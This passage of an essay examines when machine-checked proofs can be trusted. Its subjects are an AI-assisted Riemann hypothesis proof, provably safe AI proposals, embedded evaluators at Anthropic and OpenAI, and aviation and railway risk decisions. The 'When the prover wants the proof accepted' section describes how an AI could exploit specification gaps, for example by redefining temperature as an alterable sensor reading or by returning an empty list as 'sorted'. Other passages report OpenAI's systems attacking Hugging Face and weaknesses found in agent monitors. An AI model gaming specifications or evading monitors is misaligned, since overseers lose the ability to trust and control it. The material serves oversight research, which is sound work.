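Tao shares some of De Millo and Lipton's concern. In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. Engineers already model fluids well without such a theorem, so most of the problem's value lies in what people learn by solving it. If a machine produces an answer first, people may lose the incentive to look for an explanation. Tao still counts a proof that people have yet to digest as a proof, whereas De Millo and Lipton hold that it "fails to function as a proof at all".

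Events since the release partly support Tao's view. Besides the compact version, Sernau's group published a longer one of about 300,000 lines of code, with notes for human readers. Jay estimates that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of prose if it had as many lines to the page as the original. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but he describes it as a work in progress, and the central inequality still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. A shorter proof is easier to study, and people now have a clearer idea of how the argument is structured, but they do not yet understand it.

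De Millo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one result and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and answer questions from the floor. Alpöge could do this, and plans to give talks and write the proof up. Tao considers it an advantage that there is a human author to ask. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its 722 papers, which Friedman considers a deliberate choice, so readers with questions have no named person to ask.

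### Who gains from the verdict

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells the model that helped him, and he made his announcement a day after the company's shares began trading. He denied that the timing was a publicity move. Torres notes that Alpöge had discussed the announcement with Anthropic's leadership because of what he called "a constraint to respect". The organisation that develops Lean endorsed the certificate, and it also benefits when Lean is used to settle a famous problem. De Millo and Lipton have a stake on the other side because they have defended the same thesis for nearly fifty years.

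These interests matter less because outsiders don't have to take anyone's word. Anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the check, and people at several universities did so within days. By contrast, when Mochizuki's institute accepted his proof of the abc conjecture, other mathematicians could not see how it had reached that decision. Anthropic's interest is a better reason for caution about claims that no program checked, such as how much of the mathematics came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

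Companies and researchers also gain by being first. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, people now use Lean to time-stamp theorems, claiming them before writing them up in a form others can follow. This practice encourages the kind of release that Tao ranked last. De Millo and Lipton report that some of OpenAI's papers now go to expert referees before release, but object that the referees are hand-picked.

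### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but its process for accepting one takes much longer than the Lean community's. 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) explains that the institute considers a solution for the prize only after formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved when that report appeared, two days after the release.

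Alpöge's proof does not yet meet the first condition, because a Lean archive on a personal website is not a journal publication. Two years of scrutiny would be a poor substitute for the checks already run. Kempe's mistake went undetected for 11 years in print and the flaw in OCB2 for 14, both longer than the waiting period. Broad acceptance is a stronger requirement, and Mochizuki's proof would still fail it after more than five years in a journal.

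Mathematicians may accept Alpöge's proof before they understand it. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, was inclined to believe it within two days, although he expected the ideas to take time to understand. The institute loses little by waiting, because the proof will be just as valid in two years and the prize rewards a contribution to mathematics as well as a correct answer. A programmer deciding whether to trust Miller's test has no reason to wait for the prize, but does need to know that someone has read the statements about L-functions, which the certificate of 21 November did not cover.

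## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Levent Alpöge and Claude together found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that programs could check, so nobody had to trust either of them to accept it. Some researchers want to handle dangerous AI systems in the same way. An untrusted AI would supply a formal proof with every program, design or action it proposed, and a simple trusted checker would decide whether to allow it. This already works for some exactly stated properties of software, but nobody knows how to state exactly what it means for a large AI model to be safe. The companies that build these models instead publish written safety arguments, and in 2026 they began letting outside evaluators into their offices to examine those arguments.

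### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

The idea extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula set out in a 1998 thesis. Someone willing to run strangers' programs publishes a safety rule. A stranger does the hard work of finding a formal proof that a program obeys the rule, then sends the proof with the program. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself what must be proved, checks the proof, and refuses to run the program if the check fails.

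Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed that advanced AI do most of the work in four steps: discovering how to do a task, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. People would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expected the finished systems to be mostly ordinary programs, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. A neural network might learn how to do something, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into code with a proof.

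Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted hardware to enforce the rules. In one of their examples, terrorists ask an AI to design a deadly virus. The design software, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that would spread the virus would each work only if given a proof of safety. They compare this to drug regulation, except that chips would enforce the rules. They argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true, but a proof makes something impossible only if the specification forbids it and the hardware works as described.

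### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, gave such proposals a common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is accurate.

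Suppose an AI designs the controller for a vaccine refrigerator that should stay at 5 °C. Let x be the number of degrees above or below that. In the world model, the controller removes half of the difference every minute, while heat leaking in or out shifts the temperature by some amount d, which is never more than one degree either way:

new x = x/2 + d.

The specification requires the temperature to stay within two degrees of the target. If x is at most 2 in either direction, the new x is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2. A refrigerator that starts within the limits therefore stays within them, and the verifier can confirm this in one line, whoever designed the controller. If someone leaves the door open and d is 3, the world model no longer describes the refrigerator, which could go from 7 °C to 9 °C in a minute even though the theorem is still true.

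### Reading outside memory, and causing serious harm

How much a proof relies on each part depends on the property being proved. Take a program that looks up a name in an alphabetical list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating this with what is left. If the remaining entries run from place L to place H, the program reads the entry at (L + H)/2, rounded down. We want to prove that it never reads outside the list. L and H start at the two ends of the list and only move inwards, the midpoint always lies between them, and the program stops when no entries are left. So every place it reads is in the list.

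This argument assumes that the computer can add any two whole numbers. Many programs use numbers with 32 binary digits, which go up to 2,147,483,647. In a very long list, L might be 1.5 billion and H 2 billion. Their sum is too large to store, and on typical hardware it comes out as −794,967,296. Half of that is negative, so it can't be a position in the list. If the checker has an accurate description of the machine, it will reject the proof, and the programmer can calculate L + (H − L)/2 instead, which never gets too large. A person has to read one sentence about the list and trust the description of the machine, while the checker can handle the steps, which are the difficult part.

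Now suppose a company wants to prove that a language model never helps to cause serious harm. The programme director Nora Ammann, who oversees British government funding for this kind of research, suggests in Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, that a specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For each answer the model gives, this would mean

P(harm with the answer) − P(harm with no answer) ≤ ε,

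where ε is some very small number. This looks as exact as the rule about the list, but the probabilities have to come from a world model that includes the people asking. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask how much of a drug is fatal, and the same answer would help only one of them to kill. If the world model contained only nurses, the proof would be easy and worthless.

Someone also has to define "serious harm" and choose ε. If ε is one in a billion and the model gives a billion answers a day, the limit allows an average of one additional serious harm a day. The rule also applies to each answer separately, but a user could assemble a dangerous plan from several answers that each seem harmless.

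The company could instead prove something easier, such as that no answer reaches a user unless a second model has rated it as harmless. That proof might cover only a few lines of code, and its steps would be trivial. But the specification requires only a rating of harmless, so whether the proof protected anyone would depend on how well the second model recognised harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier problems such as computer security. Even these need careful specification. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

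### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. If so, a proof can cover only an approximation of physical events. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body good enough to predict everything the DNA might do there. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had earlier suggested that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".

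Omohundro replied to Dickson that known physics already covers everything people ordinarily encounter, and that engineers have well-tested models for their own fields. This answers Goertzel better than it answers Dickson, because revisions to physics now mostly concern extreme conditions, such as those near black holes. But even if we know the laws that govern every atom in a new virus, nobody can calculate from them what it would do to a patient, so biologists have to find out by experiment.

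Omohundro's other reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever exists, and can use simple guardrails that need only a simple model. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a plane that can't be flown into buildings. A plane flying at 100 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 1.8 kilometres. If it is heading straight for a protected zone with a long, straight edge, it must start to turn at least that far away. A guardrail could take over at three kilometres, which leaves a margin for wind and for errors in the plane's position. The proof needs some mechanics, an accurate map and a limit on those errors, but no model of what the pilot or the AI is trying to do.

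This is a good reply for planes and other machines where a few measurements separate safe actions from unsafe ones. It does not work for the DNA, because no simple measurement separates harmless strands from dangerous ones. It also does not cover effects on other people's systems. Even if a program sends only valid requests to a database on the internet, one of them may trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, a proof would have to include the code of every server the program might contact.

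Omohundro says his aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is much narrower than proving that an AI will always behave well. A hostile AI could still act through equipment without guardrails, and he accepts that AI systems hidden from the checkers could be a very serious problem. Dickson's objection therefore defeats the broad promise of provably safe AI, at least for now, but it does not defeat many useful, narrower guarantees.

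### What people have proved so far

Researchers have proved exact properties of some small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid one another. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for one piece of advice stays below a fixed limit. The proof covered every combination of inputs in the stated range, which testing could not do.

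Each network had 300 units. A unit of this kind passes on its input if the input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. To see why size matters, take a network with only two units that computes

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between −1 and 2. We want to prove that the result is never more than 1. If we look at the units separately, the first outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, so we only learn that the result is at most 2. We have to consider which units are on. If both are off, the result is 0. If only the first is on, the result is x, which is then at most 1. If both are on, it is x − (x − 1) = 1. Two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid examining most of them. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the properties people most want to prove about them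 are much harder to state.

Ammann hopes to avoid some of this work by having AI find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Maurer used one to prove that his sorting program stops, a quantity that falls at every step and can never drop below zero. An AI might find a similar quantity to show that a power grid controlled by a neural network returns to a stable state. Engineers could also pair the network with a monitor and a simpler backup controller, and prove that the combination is safe without proving much about the network.

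Proofs about ordinary software have reached a far larger scale, such as Claude's 180 million lines of proof on the security of 123 libraries. Proof-based work also receives public funding. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple designed, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to use AI in settings such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

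AI improved faster than the programme expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have rejected every team that applied to build specialised AI for the project, because he expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Eight new projects, which share £22 million, are meant to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices.

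Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's change of course fits Dickson's view that proofs are more promising for software, but it is only weak evidence, because ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and securing Android code is still an aim.

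In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an authority publish formal rules and that an AI prove each answer follows from those rules and a set of signed documents. They built working examples for calculating tax, checking that self-driving cars comply with rules, and explaining recommendations. In the tax example, the proof can show that the AI applied the published rules correctly to someone's documents. They acknowledge that their method does not show that the documents are genuine or the rules correct, and that it does not cover free-form prose, which is most of what language models produce.

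### When the prover wants the proof accepted

An AI may have been trained to get its proofs accepted, or may have its own reasons for wanting an action approved. Dalrymple points out that a trusted kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones. Apart from faults in the checker like those found in Lean, this prevents invalid steps in the proof, but not flaws in the specification like the one that let a model "sort" a list by returning an empty one.

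A prover that searches for gaps in a specification is much more dangerous than one that finds them by accident. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the designs that meet a specification is dangerous because of something the specification leaves out. An honest AI that submits one of these designs at random has a one in 10,000 chance of submitting a dangerous one. An AI that searches 10,000 of them for a dangerous design has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, which it can then submit with a valid proof.

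Inspectors therefore need to concentrate on what the kernel takes as given. In the refrigerator proof, they could look for trouble in several places:

- The statement might leave something out. It limits the temperature but not the humidity, so an AI could satisfy it with a design that ruins the labels on the vaccines. Inspectors can ask a second team, or another AI, to search for bad designs that pass.
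- The assumptions might contradict each other. If one line says that heat shifts the temperature by at most one degree a minute and another says that it shifts it by at least two, no refrigerator fits both. The AI could then prove anything, even that the vaccines stay cold with the power off. Inspectors can ask for one example that satisfies every assumption.
- A definition might replace the thing people care about with something the AI can control. If "temperature" means the sensor's reading, an AI that can alter the reading can meet the specification while the vaccines spoil.
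- The proof might be about a different program from the one that runs the refrigerator. A digital fingerprint of the program can connect the two.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people inspect those specifications and assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI help people write the specification. This is risky if the same AI then has to satisfy it, because the AI could leave a gap to exploit. A different AI might notice the gap, but it might also miss it if it learned from similar data. One open question Ammann lists is how much useful work people can get from AI in this field if it turns out to be less reliable or less well aligned with their intentions.

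### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI support their claims about their most advanced models with risk reports and safety cases, which combine test results with written arguments. People have to check these because no program can. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" them is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Evaluators, like people who want a formal proof, therefore lack an exact statement of what needs to be true.

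The main outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It used to work mostly from documents. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists the material METR received, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

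METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster.

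Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

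Byrne's distinction is fair. Anthropic's reason may be genuine, but it applies to competitors, not to a committee of MPs, although a leak from the committee could reach a competitor. Until someone else sees the evidence, anyone who relies on the report is relying on METR, much as Hardwig's layman relies on an expert.

METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In METR's favour, its published verdicts have not always suited the companies, whereas the panels that reviewed CERN's collider always reported that it was safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the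 risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Updates* also lists exercises at both Anthropic and OpenAI in which its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. He made the promise after OpenAI's AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope.

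Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research describes its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the project's terms for publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these two arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

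| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks from early December, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
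| Further limits on publishing | None stated in its November reports | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

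The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because those models may be the most capable ones, and the public would learn nothing about them from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

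Critics have concentrated on access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

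The companies also control much of the timing. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask the evaluators to delay publishing it. Outsiders used to test a model mainly when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In its first project at OpenAI, METR is examining the company's largest training run of one kind, and it can choose its own priorities within the agreed limits.

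Formal proofs might eventually ease the conflict between secrecy and checking. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A company could use one to show that a program passed a particular check while keeping the program secret. But the company and the public would first need to agree on an exact statement to prove, and nobody has such a statement for most of the questions METR and the other evaluators are asking.

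## Deciding whether to act on a safety proof

Aircraft manufacturers, unlike AI companies, can often state exactly what their software should do, so aviation regulators have been able to write rules for when a proof can replace a test. Their inspectors do not have to follow every step of a proof, because the manufacturer must document what it proved, what it assumed and who checked the work. An official in another field can ask for the same information, then weigh the risk of acting against the downsides of waiting.

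### How a proof helps to certify an aircraft

Manufacturers have to show that aircraft software meets the DO-178 standard. Under an older version, they found it hard to get credit for a proof. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes one user's complaint that there was "no objective criteria" for judging a project that used proof. The current version, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The European regulator, EASA, recognises both in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

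According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus used a proof tool called Caveat in 2002 to replace tests of individual functions in software for the A380 airliner. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that Airbus first needed the certification authorities' agreement, and that it later used the method on the A350 and the A400M. Engineers write a formal statement of what each function must do. For example, a function that controls a valve might have to return an opening between 0 and 100 per cent for every valid pressure reading. They then write the function in C, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirement for all valid readings, not just the ones a test would try.

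When a manufacturer relies on tests, inspectors ask how much of the code the tests ran. That measure does not apply to a proof, so under DO-333 the manufacturer has to show four other things:

- It has proved every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input. A program can look for gaps between the cases, but no formal method can find every requirement that people forgot to write.
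- Each output depends only on the inputs that the designers intended.
- Every piece of code serves some requirement. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the code to find parts that can never run.

A proof about C code also has to hold for the machine code on the aircraft. A manufacturer could qualify the compiler by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for this job, but few do because it takes so much work. Airbus examines the compiler's output instead. DO-178C rules out unsound tools, which might miss errors they are meant to exclude, and a separate document, DO-330, covers tool qualification. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, partly because its engineers write the higher-level requirements in ordinary language.

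Moy and Ledinot report that proving functions takes Airbus less effort overall than testing them. Most of the article's authors work for companies that build aircraft or sell verification tools, so another manufacturer would be wise to run a trial first. Moy and Ledinot also report that between 1992 and 2013 no death was attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Manufacturers achieved that impressive record mostly by testing, and it excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Rushby (2009) says in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

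### When an official can multiply small chances

Aircraft designers try to limit each of the most serious failures to a rate of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby explains where the figure comes from. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about ten million hours in total. Suppose 100 failures could bring an aircraft down. If designers expect none of them to happen in those hours, each can have a rate of only about one in a billion per flight hour.

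Nobody can confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again is about even. Testers would have to run a system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have about even odds that it will last another billion.

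Engineers often add a second system in case the first one fails. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its makers had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. Even if the second system were equally reliable, it wouldn't follow that both would fail together at most once in a million emergencies.

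Multiplying the two systems' failure rates to estimate how often both fail would be a mistake, because some emergencies are harder to handle than others. Suppose that one emergency in 100 is hard, and that each system fails in a tenth of the hard ones and never in the rest. Each system then fails once in 1,000 emergencies. In a hard emergency, both fail one time in 100, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Over all emergencies, they fail together once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as the one in a million that multiplying gives.

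In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found that multiplying probabilities is legitimate when the second system is what they call "possibly perfect". Such a system is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults at all. Sizewell's hard-wired second system, which works without software, inspired the idea. A small program with a formal proof is another candidate.

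Let A be the complicated, tested system and B the simple, proved one. If B has no faults, it works in every emergency. If it has a fault, we can assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Both systems then fail only if A fails and B has a fault. Any fault in B has been there since engineers built it, so a hard emergency cannot make one more likely, and we can multiply the chance that A fails by the chance that B has a fault. If A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and there is a one in 100 chance that B has any fault, the chance that both fail in a given emergency is at most one in 100,000.

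The argument has some conditions. "No faults" has to mean that B never allows the accident, which is more than having a valid proof, because the specification might be wrong. If a test ever shows B failing, its makers can no longer claim that it is perfect and must replace it. And A and B must not share a weakness, such as a sensor or a misunderstanding about what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby add the chance of a shared weakness, C, as a separate term:

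P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for shared faults. With the other numbers unchanged, the total is one in 50,000. If a much better proof makes a fault in B a hundred times less likely, the product falls to one in ten million, but the total falls only to about one in 99,000 because C stays the same.

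An aircraft incident in February 2005 shows how a shared weakness can defeat a backup. Two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. That computer was producing the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The pumps and the warning system depended on the same faulty assessment of the computer's health.

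The chances in the formula are themselves uncertain. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and 90 per cent confident that the chance of a fault in B is below one in 10,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* combines such judgements cautiously by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. The doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, so the assessor can be 85 per cent confident that A and B will both fail in fewer than one in 100 million emergencies.

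Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a simple guardrail on an AI system, such as one that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, could also be "possibly perfect". Engineers cannot yet expect this of a self-driving car's guardrail that must recognise pedestrians, because that guardrail would depend on machine learning too.

### Six questions for the official

Suppose the official with the signalling proof has to decide whether the new system can replace a line's old one, and that a program has checked the proof. The official can ask six questions, some of them much like the hospital's about its pump. The order saves work, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless:

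1. What exactly does the theorem claim? An engineer from outside the company should put it into plain words, and the official should then try to think of accidents that it allows.
2. What does the proof assume? Each assumption needs a piece of evidence and the name of someone who checked it on this line. If nobody has tested whether trains report their positions in tunnels, someone can do that before anyone examines the proof.
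3. Who checked the steps, and with which program? Someone outside the company should be able to run the check again.
4. How independent were the checks? Two engineers who relied on the same out-of-date map of the track made one check of the map, not two.
5. Who gains if the official says yes? A stake in the answer does not make the proof wrong, but it shows which of the earlier answers need a second source.
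6. What happens if the proof is wrong? If the worst result is a few late trains, rough answers to the other questions will do. If people could die, the official needs to estimate how likely that is.

### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The official looks ten years ahead and, with advice from engineers, estimates three chances:

- There is a 1 per cent chance that the theorem leaves out a dangerous situation.
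- There is a 4 per cent chance that an important assumption is false on this line.
- There is a 0.1 per cent chance that a fault in the checker let through an invalid proof.

The official can add these to get an upper limit on the chance that the guarantee fails:

P(guarantee fails) ≤ 1% + 4% + 0.1% = 5.1%.

The sum is a valid upper limit even if the problems are connected, because counting a case twice when two of them occur together can only make the total too high. The limit holds only if the list is complete, so anything else that could defeat the guarantee, such as a compiler error, has to go under one of the three headings.

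The makers offer to run the proof through a second checker. Suppose this checker is independent of the first and also has a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting an invalid proof. The chance that both accept an invalid proof is one in a million, and the total falls from 5.1 per cent to just over 5 per cent. No number of further checkers could bring the total below 5 per cent. If engineers instead spend three months measuring position reports in the tunnels, and this lets them find and fix half of the false assumptions, the total falls to 3.1 per cent.

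These proportions fit the studies of verified software, where most faults were in unverified code. But the proportions change if the proof's author may have searched for a fault in the checker. If the official therefore puts the chance of a checker fault at 5 per cent, the total is 10 per cent, and a good second checker could remove almost half of it.

The official also needs to know how likely an accident is if the guarantee fails, as with the formula for flawed arguments about colliders. Suppose that a failed guarantee leads to a collision within ten years one time in ten, and that a collision kills 20 people. The expected number of deaths with the new system is

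0.051 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.10.

If the old signalling has a 2 per cent chance of causing a collision over the same period, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. On these figures the official should approve the new system, even though there is a 5 per cent chance that the proof's guarantee fails. The two systems would be equally dangerous if that chance were 20 per cent, so the official needs to know only that it is well below 20 per cent, not whether it is 3 or 8.

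The answer depends heavily on the chance of a collision if the guarantee fails. If a failure were certain to cause a collision, the new system's expected deaths would be about 1, and the official should refuse it.

The railway could also keep the old system running alongside the new one and let a train go only when both agree. The old system is then the tested channel and the new one is the possibly perfect channel. If they share no weaknesses, the chance of a collision is at most 2 per cent of 5.1 per cent, or about one in 1,000, and the expected number of deaths falls to 0.02. But if both systems rely on the same position reports, the official cannot use this multiplication to reduce the 4 per cent for false assumptions. The expected number of deaths is then about 0.08, not much better than with the new system alone. The railway would also have more delays, because either system could stop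 a train unnecessarily.

### What waiting can reveal

The tunnel measurements are worth having, but people keep travelling under the old signalling while engineers make them. The table is based on the same figures and on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years.

| Choice | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep the old system | 0.40 |
| Install the new system now | 0.10 |
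| Measure for three months, then install | 0.07 |
| Measure for two years, then install | 0.13 |
| Install now and measure during the first three months | 0.06 |

A three-month delay is worthwhile here, but a delay of more than about 14 months would cause more deaths than the measurements would prevent. The best choice is to install the system and measure at the same time, provided the engineers can fix any problem while it is running.

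If an official waits a month and nobody finds a mistake in a proof, the official can be more confident in it, but how much more depends on how hard people looked. Suppose a new proof has an even chance of being flawed. If many experts are studying it and would expose 80 per cent of flaws within a month, a month with no reported flaw reduces the chance of a flaw to 17 per cent. If hardly anyone is reading it and only 5 per cent of flaws would come to light, the chance is still 49 per cent. A fixed waiting period, such as the Clay institute's two years, is therefore worth more for a famous result than for an obscure one.

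In April 2024, users of encryption had to decide whether to wait. Many new encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. A typical problem is to find the shortest distance between any two points. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions. NIST, the American standards institute, had chosen two lattice methods, Kyber and Dilithium, as candidates for new standards.

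On 10 April, the cryptographer Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a fast quantum algorithm for some of these problems in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024). For a lattice with n dimensions, it was supposed to estimate the shortest distance to within a factor of roughly n^4.5, whereas the error of known fast methods grows almost exponentially with n. Chen wrote that the algorithm did not break NIST's candidates. Kyber, for example, does arithmetic with numbers below 3,329. Chen's attack needed that limit to be at least n², ignoring some smaller factors, which is more than 260,000 for the smallest version of Kyber.

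Some experts immediately began working out which methods the attack would break. In a thread that D P (2024) started on NIST's public forum, one participant calculated that Dilithium's numbers might be large enough for the attack to work, and another replied that the first had left out some factors. A third, Divesh Aggarwal, told them it was more important to check whether the algorithm was correct.

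Checking the proof was hard even for specialists. Aaronson (2024) wrote in *That IACR preprint* after a week that the leading experts were studying Chen's paper and none was ready to give a verdict. The algorithm had nine steps and used tools new to the field. A commenter on the post reported that another researcher had already published an objection, but that Chen had said it was not a problem. An official following the discussion could not have told who was right. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen thanked them, said he did not know how to fix it, and withdrew the claim.

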